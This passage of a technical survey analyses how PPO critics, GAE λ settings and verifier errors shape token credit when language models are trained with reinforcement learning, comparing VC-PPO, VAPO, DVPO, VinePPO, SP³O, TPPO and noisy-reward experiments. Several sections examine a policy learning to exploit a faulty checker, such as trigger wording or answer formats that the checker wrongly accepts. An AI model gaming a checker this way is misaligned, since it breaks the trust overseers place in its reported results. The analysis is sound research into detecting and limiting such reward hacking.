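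Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes. The first is value pretraining. Before training the policy, they freeze it, sample responses from it, and train the critic on the Monte Carlo returns until the critic's loss is low. The loss fell quickly at first, which they interpret as the critic finding the right range, and then slowly, as it learned which tokens raise the chance of success. After value pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

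The score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, varied with the amount of pretraining. After 100 steps of policy training, it was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic overfits beyond 100 pretraining steps.

The second change is a separate λ for each network. Ordinary PPO uses one λ for both the policy's advantages and the critic's training targets. At 0.95, the λⁿ decay leaves almost none of the final reward in the targets for early states of a long response, so the critic learns mostly from its own estimates. VC-PPO sets the critic's λ to 1 and keeps the policy's at 0.95, because a lower λ makes the policy updates less noisy.

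Both changes make the critic better at predicting the reported reward, including the checker's mistakes. If the initial policy sometimes triggers a mistake, the critic can learn it during pretraining, and early tokens then receive most of the error starting with the first policy update. If the initial policy never triggers the mistake, the critic can't learn it until the policy begins to trigger it during fine-tuning.

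The table gives results for responses within a context of 8,000 tokens. Pass@1 is the average success rate of single attempts, and pass@32 is the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces contains programming problems. All runs except PPO and GRPO used a pretrained critic.

| Run | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@32 | GPQA | Codeforces |
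|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 63.0 | – | – |
| VC-PPO without separate λ | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| VC-PPO, full method | 41.9 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
| Actor λ = 0.9 | 34.3 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| Actor λ = 0.95 | 41.3 | 73.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| Actor λ = 0.99 | 41.9 | 76.7 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| Actor λ = 1.0 | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

The full VC-PPO method scored above GRPO on AIME pass@1, but it scored below GRPO without a separate λ. With a 16,000-token context, VC-PPO reached 48.8% on AIME against 38.9% for GRPO, but the two scored about the same on GPQA and Codeforces. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied across repeated runs, so the 0.6-point difference between actor λ values of 0.95 and 0.99 is too small to interpret.

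The run without separate λ and the run with an actor λ of 1.0 have identical scores on three of the four measures, differing only on Codeforces. The full method's scores also nearly match those of the run with an actor λ of 0.99, although the paper states a default of 0.95. The paper explains neither match. Perhaps "without separate λ" means λ = 1 for both networks, which would make the first two runs the same configuration. If so, the gain from 29.4 to 41.9 comes from lowering the actor's λ, and no run in the table shows what happens when a pretrained critic learns with λ = 0.95, which is the problem that the separate λ was meant to solve.

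### Can the policy use any value function without bias?

Yuan and colleagues justify the separate λ by claiming that any value function can be used in GAE without biasing the policy gradient. They correctly drop V(s_t) from the formula because it is a baseline. But the later value estimates in the k-step returns, whose weights total 1 − λⁿ, depend on the action, so they do not drop out.

A critic with the same error in every state can still bias the policy's choice of when to end a response. If the critic is too low by c everywhere, the error in V(s_t) adds c to the credit for every possible next token, so it doesn't change how the tokens compare. The errors in later estimates subtract c(1 − λⁿ) if the response continues for n more steps, but nothing if it ends immediately. The policy therefore has a false incentive of c(1 − λⁿ) to stop, which is 0.99c for n = 100 and λ = 0.95. A critic that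 is too high by c creates an equally large incentive to keep writing.

A constant error in the critic changes the comparison between stopping and continuing, because it shifts every value estimate except the value after the last token, which is zero by definition. The same error in the final reward would be harmless because it would shift the outcome of every response equally. The critic can have this kind of error when a checker replaces a reward model as the source of rewards. A critic copied from the reward model may start at around −5, while the checker's rewards lie between −1 and 1.

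VC-PPO relies only on the narrower claim that the critic can be trained with a different λ from the one used to compute the policy's advantages, and that claim is true. Any bias comes from the critic's remaining error, not from the difference between the two λs.

### Tying λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ covers a smaller share of a long response than of a short one. In April 2025, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, a follow-up to VC-PPO from the same company, proposed a rule that sets the actor's λ separately for each response:

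$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\,\ell}$$

ℓ is the number of tokens in the response, and α is a constant set to 0.05 (not the step size of TD learning). The rule gives λ = 0.80 for 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. For fewer than 20 tokens, λ would be negative, so the rule needs a minimum value.

The rule sets the GAE cutoff, 1/(1 − λ), to 5% of the response length. The final reward has a direct weight of about 37% for a token 5% of the way back from the end, but only about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, for the opening token of a long response. The rule therefore extends the reward's direct influence further back in long responses, but not close to the beginning. Advantage estimates for early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic, which *VAPO* trains at λ = 1 after a pretraining phase.

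The full system makes seven changes to PPO. The table shows the average score on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts per problem when one change is missing. All runs started from the Qwen2.5 32B base model.

| Missing change | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Separate λ for actor and critic | 33 |
| Length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Higher limit on increases in token probability | 46 |
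| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Extra imitation of accepted answers | 54 |
| Several responses per prompt | 55 |
| All seven (plain PPO) | 5 |

Removing any of the three changes to the critic and GAE lowers the score more than removing any other change. The changes clearly depend on one another, because the losses from removing each one separately add up to 123 points, while using all of them together gains only 55. For example, the run without value pretraining suffered the same length collapse as plain PPO, which leaves little for the other changes to improve. *VAPO* reports scores of 60 to 61 in three repetitions of the full method, but does not report repeating the runs with a change missing.

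Removing the separate λ lowered the score from 60 to 33, which *VAPO* attributes to the reward signal decaying on its way back through the response. This explanation suggests that the run used a critic λ below 1, so the drop may be better evidence for training the critic at λ = 1 than the ambiguous row in the VC-PPO table.

A wrong reward can also affect early tokens through the imitation term in *VAPO*, which has a weight of 0.1 and makes every token in an accepted answer more likely. This term uses neither the critic nor λ, so if the checker accepts a wrong answer, the term gives the first token as much weight as the last.

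### A critic that stays fixed

In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) remove the reward from policy training. In the usual setup for learning from human preferences, people compare responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and a critic then learns from the reward model. They argue that once the comparisons are complete, the critic can learn nothing that the data doesn't already imply. Their method, decoupled value policy optimization (DVPO), trains a value model directly on the preference data, freezes it, and uses its estimate for each token as that token's advantage.

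A lemma supports this by showing that if the value estimates from both routes are close to the true ones, the policy gradients are close too. The lemma assumes this accuracy on text from the preference dataset and gives no guarantee for text that the policy starts to write later, where the policy may find and exploit an overestimate.

In tests with Llama 3 8B Instruct, DVPO scored 39.2 and PPO scored 36.3 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to difficult prompts. With the base version of Llama 3 8B, the scores were 11.8 and 11.7. On held-out data, DVPO's frozen value model was 68.1% accurate and PPO's critic was 60.6% accurate. On prompts from another dataset, accuracy fell to 63.3% for the frozen model and 57.5% for the critic.

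DVPO trains its value model before policy training and then keeps it fixed, so the effect of a wrong reward depends on when the error arises. If the people who compared the responses favoured confident but false answers, the value model can learn that preference. It then rewards tokens that sound confident as soon as they appear, in every response, and no choice of λ weakens the effect. A reward source that fails after policy training starts has no effect, because DVPO no longer uses one. Correcting an error at that stage also has no effect unless someone retrains the value model.

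Freezing the critic can also stop an exploit from pulling in earlier actions. In the earlier example with two routes, an up-to-date critic raised the value of the route to the false success from 0.5 to 1 as the policy learned to exploit it. A critic frozen at the start would keep it at 0.5, so the false incentive to take the route would not grow. It would just as surely miss a route that had become more valuable because the policy had learned to finish it correctly. (DVPO also gives its value model samples of the policy's other answers, so its estimates can change somewhat as the policy does.)

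Ordinary PPO corrects its critic's predictions using the reward model's score for each finished response, so overestimates of unfinished text tend to shrink. This doesn't help if the reward model scores the finished text too high. DVPO lacks this correction. Huang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DVPO's critic can inherit biases from the preference data and may fail when conditions change a lot. They suggest refreshing it periodically with new preferences.

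### Why Open-Reasoner-Zero did well with λ = 1

A few weeks after VC-PPO, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result for the actor's λ. The team trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO at λ = 1 and γ = 1, using a checker that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model, built on the same base model, had scored 47.0% after about ten times as many training steps.

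They also compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.95. At λ = 1, the training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8. At 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable. In VC-PPO, by contrast, lowering the actor's λ from 1 to 0.95 raised the AIME score from 29.4% to 41.3%.

The disagreement probably comes mainly from the state of the critic. Hu and colleagues started theirs from the base model with a random output layer and did not pretrain it. Errors in such a critic can bias the policy at λ = 0.95 but not at λ = 1. All the VC-PPO runs that varied the actor's λ used a pretrained critic with its own λ of 1, so lowering the actor's λ could reduce noise with less risk of bias. The *Open-Reasoner-Zero* comparison may also have changed the critic's targets along with the actor's λ, since ordinary PPO uses one λ for both. However, the paper's formula for the critic's loss uses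 the full return, so the targets would not have changed if the code follows the formula.

Batch size may also have contributed. Hu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 128 prompts, so each policy update averaged over 8,192 responses. The VC-PPO paper doesn't state its batch size. The plain PPO baseline in *VAPO* also sampled 8,192 responses at a time, but split them into groups of 512 for separate updates. If VC-PPO did the same, the standard deviation of the noise in each update would have been about four times that in Hu and colleagues' updates, assuming comparable responses, and lowering λ would have helped more. Yuan and colleagues recommend a lower actor λ to converge faster with limited computing power, which leaves open whether the λ = 1 run would have caught up with more training.

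The difference in starting models is a less convincing explanation. VC-PPO started from a model that had already seen examples of long reasoning, while the main *Open-Reasoner-Zero* runs started from base models. But Hu and colleagues also tested λ on a Llama 3.1 model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, and λ = 1 again gave the most stable training.

*VAPO* objects that *Open-Reasoner-Zero* only matched methods without a critic, while *VAPO*'s own system scored 60. That gap doesn't settle the dispute over λ, because the two systems also differ in their data, critic training, loss function and sampling. The λ comparisons in VC-PPO and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* also use different measures, since VC-PPO reports test scores and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* mainly shows training reward and response length. A direct test would vary the actor's λ with and without value pretraining, keep the critic's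 λ at 1, and repeat each run at several batch sizes. If the critic is the main cause, an actor λ of 0.95 should do worse than 1 without pretraining and at least as well with it.

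## Can the critic tell which part of a response deserves credit?

A critic can predict fairly well whether a response will succeed and still fail to identify the step where the response went wrong. With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, a token's true advantage is the change it makes in the value, V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). So to give tokens separate credit, a critic has to estimate these changes accurately, as well as the average value.

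### Checking the critic against fresh continuations

A language model can resume writing from any unfinished text, so researchers can measure a state's value directly. They hold the text so far fixed, let the same policy write K different endings, and average the rewards:

$$\hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{(k)}$$

Suppose 96 of 128 continuations succeed from one point in a solution, but only 32 of 128 succeed from a point two sentences later. The value has fallen from 0.75 to 0.25, so those two sentences probably contain a mistake. An accurate critic's estimate would fall by about the same amount.

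The averages are noisy: at a true success rate of 50%, an average over 128 continuations has a standard error of 0.044, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.063. The test can detect a serious mistake between two distant points, but not the effect of most single tokens. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) points out that continuations from the state before a token will often choose that same token again, which shrinks the measured difference. If the policy chooses the token with probability p, the value changes by only (1 − p) times the gap in success rate between that token and its alternatives. For example, if the policy chooses a token 95% of the time, and the success rate is 60% with that token and 20% with the alternatives, the token changes the value by 0.02.

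*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, adds that feeding the text back into the model may not restore the exact internal state it had while writing. If it doesn't, the average is unbiased only for the restarted model.

The same checker scores the continuations and the original response, so the test measures value under the reported reward. If the checker accepts any response containing "python", a critic that has learned this will do well on the test, while one that predicts true correctness will do badly.

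### VinePPO replaces the critic with averages

In 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's critics often estimated the expected return poorly on mathematics problems and barely beat random guessing at comparing alternative next steps. Their method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with averages over continuations during training. It outperformed PPO and other methods on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It was also up to three times faster in wall-clock time, even though it had to generate the extra continuations. At the same training accuracy, it had higher test accuracy.

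VinePPO gives every token in a segment of the response the same credit, which is the change in the continuations' average reward from the start of the segment to its end. For the last segment, the response's actual reward replaces the average at the end. Suppose the ten-token example is divided into five segments of two tokens, and the checker mistakenly accepts the wrong answer but correctly rejects every continuation. The tokens in the first four segments each receive 0 and the two in the last segment each receive +1, whereas a plain Monte Carlo return would give +1 to all ten tokens.

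A mistake on one of the continuations has a smaller effect. With K = 8, one false acceptance raises the average at that point by 1/8. The segment before it gains 1/8 in credit, the segment after it loses 1/8, and credit for the other segments doesn't change. Averaging doesn't reduce an exploitable error. If wording in the second segment makes the checker accept every continuation that contains it, the average rises from 0 before that segment to 1 after it, and the second segment receives the whole false reward.

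### Value flattening

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied the continuation test to Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model they trained with PPO on mathematics problems. They measured the value at 19 intermediate points in each of 64 responses, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The measured values often rose or fell sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's estimates hardly changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Li, Yan and colleagues call this value flattening. During training, the critic became better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but its estimates varied less within each response.

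They suggest two causes. The first is the critic's loss. At λ = 1, every state in a response has the same training target, the final reward R. Writing v_t for the critic's estimate at step t and v̄ for its average over the response, the squared loss splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{mean}_t\big[(R - v_t)^2\big] = (R - \bar v)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_t(v_t)$$

The first part depends only on the average estimate. The second is the variance of the estimates within the response, so the loss penalizes any variation.

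Despite this penalty, a critic whose estimates vary can have a lower loss than a flat one if the variation matches the outcome. Suppose the outcome depends on a single choice halfway through the response, and each option is equally likely. The true value is 0.5 before the choice and either 1 or 0 after it. A critic that always estimates 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. An exact critic has a variance penalty of 0.0625, but its average is closer to R, so the first part of its loss is also 0.0625, for a total of 0.125. Until the critic has learned which passages predict success, though, most variation only adds to the loss, so the penalty can keep the estimates flat.

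The second cause is that neighbouring states differ by only one token, so the critic represents them similarly and they produce similar changes to its parameters. Training on every token therefore repeats nearly the same update many times, which tends to pull neighbouring estimates together. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) instead attributes PPO's noisy credit to the discriminative critic, which maps text directly to a number, and proposes a generative critic.

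Li and colleagues also tested value flattening in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid with holes in it. The return is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so the value of each cell is the probability of reaching the goal from there. On larger grids, the critic's estimates were smoother and less accurate. The training configuration was the same for every grid size, so the critic may also have had less experience of each cell on larger grids. The experiment shows that flattening isn't limited to language models, but it doesn't distinguish the effects of the two proposed causes from those of too little training.

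### Training the critic on three states

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose SP³O, which trains the critic on only a few widely spaced states in each response. By default these are 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with another at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still estimates a value for every token, and the policy update doesn't change.

SP³O reduced the critic's mean squared error by 36% at the 30% point, 11% at the 60% point and 21% at the 90% point. These errors are calculated after subtracting each response's average, so they measure how well the critic follows changes within a response. They come from the same three positions that SP³O trains on, so they are weak evidence about the text in between. SP³O also had the lower error on the six prompts for which Li and colleagues plot whole responses.

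On Qwen3-4B-Base, SP³O averaged 45.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.6% for PPO and 39.3% for GRPO. On the eight-billion-parameter version, its gain over PPO was only 2.0 points. On six tests of general reasoning, it beat PPO by 7.3 points with the smaller model and 2.0 points with the larger one.

The tests of where to train the critic don't fit either explanation well. The four-billion-parameter model scored 44.7% or 45.6% with three fixed positions, depending on the positions, but only 36.6% with three random ones, slightly below ordinary PPO. Yet random positions reduce the number of penalized estimates just as much, and they are rarely close together, since the smallest gap between three uniformly random positions averages an eighth of the response. Random positions may do worse partly because they miss the end of the response. Removing the extra position 95% of the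 way through lowered the score by only 1.5 points but raised the rate of repetitive responses from 1% to 18%.

Training on more states didn't help either. Rewards were highest with three to eight states, and the advantage over PPO had mostly disappeared at 16 and 64. Li and colleagues note that the variation between runs was not negligible.

### How a flat critic spreads a wrong reward

Take the extreme case of a critic that gives every state in a response the same value, v. With γ = 1, every TD error before the last is v − v = 0, and the last is R − v. GAE then reduces to

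$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{n}(R - v)$$

An error of ε in the final reward changes the credit of a token n steps before the last by λⁿε. At λ = 1, the error changes every token's credit equally, as in RLOO, though the baseline here is v. At λ = 0.95, the error mainly affects the end of the response. In a long response, the last 20 tokens receive 64% of the total change in credit, and the last 60 receive 95%.

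For example, suppose v = 0.3 and the checker accepts a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. At λ = 1, every token receives +0.7 instead of −0.3. At λ = 0.95, only the last token does, and a token 100 steps earlier receives +0.004 instead of −0.002.

An accurate critic gives an exploitable error in the checker a second way to affect early tokens, because the critic's estimate rises as soon as the response starts on an approach that fools the checker. This doesn't happen with a critic whose estimate is flat along every response. All responses to a prompt start from the same state, so a flat critic must give them all the same value, v. If it learns that the checker often accepts wrong answers to this question, v rises, but no early token gains an advantage over its alternatives. At λ = 0.95, an exploit in the closing words, such as an answer format that the checker wrongly accepts, still receives nearly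 full credit. An exploit 500 tokens earlier receives less than a billionth of that credit, as does a correct decision at the same place.

At λ = 0.95, a flat critic also distorts the decision to stop, as does any critic that is too high or too low by a constant. The flat critic's estimate v is too high after a mistake that rules out success, so the update favours continuing the response. When success is already certain, v is too low and the update favours stopping.

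At λ = 1, a model can still learn about individual tokens from equal credit within a response, because credits from different responses partly cancel, as they do in GRPO. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* measured token values with continuations and found that training without a critic separated high-value tokens from low-value ones further with each update.

### When critic error is only a baseline

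At λ = 1, the credit is R − V(s_t) for any critic, so a critic error changes only the baseline and cancels out of the expected gradient. Li and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main experiments, as did Wang and colleagues, whose method TPPO also aims to improve the critic. In the ideal case, then, a better critic could have made their individual updates less noisy but could not have changed the average direction.

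How much noise a critic error adds depends on how uncertain the outcome still is. Let V be the true probability of a reward of 1, and let e be the critic error. The average squared credit is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V - e)^2\big] = V(1-V) + e^2$$

If V = 0.5, a critic error of 0.3 raises the mean squared advantage from 0.25 to 0.34. If V = 0.02, the same error raises it from 0.02 to 0.11, a more than fivefold increase. A flat critic therefore adds the most noise, relative to an exact one, when the outcome is nearly certain. After a fatal mistake, an exact critic would give the remaining tokens no credit, while a flat critic with v = 0.5 gives each of them −0.5.

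Li and colleagues write the resulting error in the gradient from N responses as

$$\Delta g = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar z_i\,\bar e_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}(z_{i,t}-\bar z_i)(e_{i,t}-\bar e_i)$$

Here z_{i,t} is the log-probability gradient of token t in response i, e_{i,t} is the critic's error at that token, and a bar marks the average over the response's T_i tokens. The first term comes from the critic's error in the response's average value, and the second from its errors in how the value changes within the response. If all responses have the same length, the sum of the two terms averages to zero over repeated batches, but it is rarely zero in a single batch.

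PPO commonly departs from this ideal in three ways. First, it often makes several passes over the same batch. After the first pass, the policy has already adapted to those tokens, and another pass repeats the same critic errors instead of averaging them with new ones.

Clipping can also let a critic's error change the policy. PPO multiplies each token's credit by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. It stops rewarding a token whose ratio has risen above a limit, often 1.2, and stops penalizing one whose ratio has fallen below another, often 0.8. Suppose two tokens, A and B, have equal merit and each had a probability of 0.5, but earlier updates have moved them to 0.65 and 0.35. If the critic's estimate is too low, both get the same positive credit, and the effects should cancel on average. But A's ratio is 1.3, so clipping removes its contribution,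 while B's ratio is 0.7 and its contribution remains. The average update therefore makes B more likely. If the estimate is too high, both credits are negative, clipping removes B's contribution, and the average update makes A less likely. In both cases, the error moves the policy back towards its old probabilities.

The third is advantage normalization, which subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by its standard deviation. Larger critic errors usually increase the standard deviation, which shrinks the credit of every token in the batch, including tokens whose values were correct. With a flat critic and λ = 0.95, normalization also magnifies the credit of the final tokens. Suppose every response has 1,000 tokens, v = 0.5, and half the responses succeed. Almost all the credits are close to zero, so the standard deviation is only 0.05. After normalization, the last token of an accepted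 response gets a credit of +9.9, compared with +1 for every token at λ = 1. About the last 45 tokens get more credit than they would at λ = 1, even if the checker accepted the response by mistake.

Clipping and reuse probably had limited effects in the SP³O experiments. Li and colleagues sampled 512 responses at a time and made two updates using 256 responses each, so the policy had changed only once before the second update.

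At λ = 1, the critic is only one possible baseline, so it can be combined with others. *Le Critique* (2026) mixes the critic's estimate with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, using an adaptive weight. This average stays reliable when the critic fits poorly, but it is the same for every token in a response.

### TPPO and the log-odds of success

Wang and colleagues tested whether PPO's critic can predict if the value rises or falls between points in a response. At five checkpoints in the training of Qwen3-8B-Base, they measured values at nine points in each of 512 responses and compared the changes between neighbouring points with the changes the critic predicted. The critic got the sign right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint, which is about chance, and 45.91% of the time at the last.

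Noise in the measured values can't easily explain the second figure. If a measured change is pure noise, its sign is random, which pulls any critic's score towards 50%, not below it. The stricter of the paper's two noise filters still left 1,339 intervals at the last checkpoint, enough that a score of 45.9% is unlikely by chance, although intervals from the same response aren't independent.

TPPO builds its critic from changes in value. If the reward is 0 or 1, the value is the probability of a reward of 1, and Bayes' rule gives its change after token a_t in terms of log-odds, where logit V = log(V/(1 − V)):

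$$\text{logit}\,V(s_{t+1}) - \text{logit}\,V(s_t) = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

If successful responses choose a token twice as often as failed ones from the same state, the token doubles the odds of success, so a value of 0.5 rises to 0.67. TPPO's critic outputs one number per state, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum to a probability. Its training still uses only the final reward, with cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. The formula describes the true values, but Wang and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee the critic will learn the correct increments.

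With a faulty checker, R = 1 means the checker accepted the response. A trigger word that is much more common in accepted responses therefore has a large positive increment, and a critic that learned the increments perfectly would credit that word for the false reward.

The sum also makes a single wrong reward change the early increments most, because each increment contributes to every later value. In a ten-token response, a false reward of 1 pushes the first increment up ten times as hard as the last. If each increment were a separate parameter, one update would raise the log-odds of the last state 5.5 times as much as those of the first. A network shares its parameters across states, so the real pattern will differ, but summing increments makes it easier for the critic to learn a slope.

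### A small gain in accuracy and a large gain in scores

To compare the critics on equal terms, Wang and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained each critic on the same task. A standard critic with the cross-entropy loss predicted the sign correctly 50.70% of the time, and TPPO's critic 52.71%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. With the stricter filter, the figures rose to 51.14% and 53.94%.

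In full training runs with eight responses per prompt, TPPO raised the average mathematics score over PPO by 7.0 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 points on Qwen3-8B-Base. A critic that gets the direction of change right 53% of the time instead of 51% seems unlikely to produce gains this large, especially at λ = 1, where the critic acts mainly as a baseline.

The critic's advantage did grow during training. At the last four checkpoints, TPPO's sign accuracy for value changes was 3.9 to 6.8 points higher than PPO's. The paper also reports a gain of 15 to 20 points in the sign accuracy of the advantages themselves, but this seems to come mostly from how the measure treats zeros. At λ = 1, the advantage is R − V, so any estimate strictly between 0 and 1 gives a positive advantage to an accepted response and a negative one to a rejected response. The reference advantage is exactly 0 if all the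 continuations earn the same reward as the original response, and almost any critic then counts as wrong. Such settled outcomes also produce intervals with no measured change in value. These were more common in the PPO run, by nearly the same margin as TPPO's gain:

| Policy updates | Extra share of intervals without measured change under PPO (points) | TPPO's gain in advantage sign accuracy (points) |
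|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| 300 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 18.9 | 19.4 |

TPPO's gain may also come from less noise in the policy updates. TPPO had smaller policy gradients, and its estimates on test problems were closer to the measured values at every position. A better estimate of the overall level would reduce noise even if the critic still missed most changes within a response. But if noise were holding PPO back, sampling more responses should have helped it too. On Qwen3-8B-Base, PPO scored 37.4% with one response per prompt and 37.5% with eight. TPPO's gain was 7.5 points with one response and about the same with eight.

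The loss function explains only part of the gain. A standard critic with the cross-entropy loss did better than ordinary PPO but worse than TPPO. TPPO's critic with the squared loss deteriorated early and ended well below both, so adding up increments doesn't help by itself.

The strength of the PPO baseline matters too. The SP³O and TPPO papers share six authors and tested the same base models on nearly the same seven mathematics benchmarks. The two papers' average scores before training were almost identical, at about 18% for the smaller model and 23% to 24% for the larger. The table gives the averages after training.

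| Base model | Paper | PPO | GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Li and colleagues (SP³O) | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Wang and colleagues (TPPO) | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Li and colleagues (SP³O) | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Wang and colleagues (TPPO) | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |

On the larger model, ordinary PPO scored 48.5% in the SP³O paper but 37.5% in the TPPO paper. The papers used different training problems, and other settings may have differed as well. TPPO gained 8.4 points over its PPO baseline, which still left it below the PPO baseline in the SP³O paper. SP³O gained only 2.0 points over that higher baseline. Some of TPPO's gain may therefore come from fixing a problem that a better-tuned PPO run would not have had.

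## What have experiments with wrong final rewards shown?

Most experiments with wrong final rewards vary the checker's mistakes but keep the return estimator fixed. They measure how accurate the model becomes and rarely examine how much credit each token receives.

### How random mistakes scale the signal

As before, ρ⁺ is the rate at which a checker accepts wrong answers (false positives) and ρ⁻ the rate at which it rejects right ones (false negatives). Suppose the mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right, and the model answers a question correctly with probability a. Right answers then earn 1 − ρ⁻ on average and wrong ones ρ⁺, so the average reward in a group of responses is

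$$\rho^+ + J a, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Subtracting this average from each side gives the expected advantages:

$$\text{right answer: } J(1-a), \qquad \text{wrong answer: } -Ja$$

With a perfect checker, the expected advantages of right and wrong answers would be 1 − a and −a, where a is the share of right answers. Random mistakes multiply both by J, known as Youden's index, which is 1 minus the rate of rejecting right answers and the rate of accepting wrong ones. If the group mean includes the response itself, both are also multiplied by (K − 1)/K, where K is the group size. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi list a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives J = 0.90. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives J = 0.50.

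If J is positive, the average update favours right answers. If J is 0, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the average update favours neither. If J is negative, training makes wrong answers more likely.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which the mistakes change too. For large groups, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the expected gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers:

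$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = \rho^+ + Ja$$

The sign still depends only on J, but the speed now also depends on which type of mistake the checker makes and how hard the question is. Rad and colleagues estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. This estimate is right if both error rates are 25% and the model solves half the questions. If the model solves only 12.8%, the gap is 36% of its value with a perfect checker, so learning starts nearly three times as slowly.

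### Training with flipped verdicts

Rad and colleagues tested the role of J by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems with unit tests and flipped the tests' verdicts at random. Their estimator was GRPO, with groups of eight and division by the standard deviation. Every token in a response received the same credit, so the experiment does not test how a token's position matters. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 updates per run. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

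| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The model changed in the direction the theory predicts, but at J = −0.1 it changed faster than predicted. With a signal a tenth as strong as the clean one, it lost nearly all of its ability in the same number of updates that training with a perfect checker took to add 8 points. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer responses, some of which hit the length limit and scored zero, which would have lowered J further.

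The two settings with J = 0.3 also produced different results. Rad and colleagues attribute this to how fast the remaining errors shrink late in training, which is in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives and 1/t with them. But that would favour the setting with only false positives, which did worse. The explanation also applies to models close to perfect accuracy, and none of the models tested exceeded 21%.

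The division by σ is a better explanation. If every question had the untrained model's success rate of 12.8%, the expected gap in a group of eight would be 33% of its clean value with false negatives only and 27% with false positives only. In very large groups, the figures would be 52% and 23%. At this success rate, 83% of the accepted answers are wrong with false positives only, and none are wrong with false negatives only. False negatives would reduce the gap more than false positives on questions that the model usually solves.

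Rad and colleagues ask whether random errors change only how fast a model learns or also where learning ends. In their theory, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect checker. They acknowledge that their experiment is too short to test this. The theory also assumes no penalty for drifting from the original model. With such a penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J moves that point closer to the original model, and more training would not make up the difference.

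### Where the flip experiments disagree

Some models tolerate far more errors than others. Gupta and Joshi report results from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (2025), in which Lv, Xie and colleagues trained models with PPO and reversed every verdict on a random share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed (an average J of 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals. With 50% reversed (J = 0), it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although we would expect only slower learning at that level (J = 0.4).

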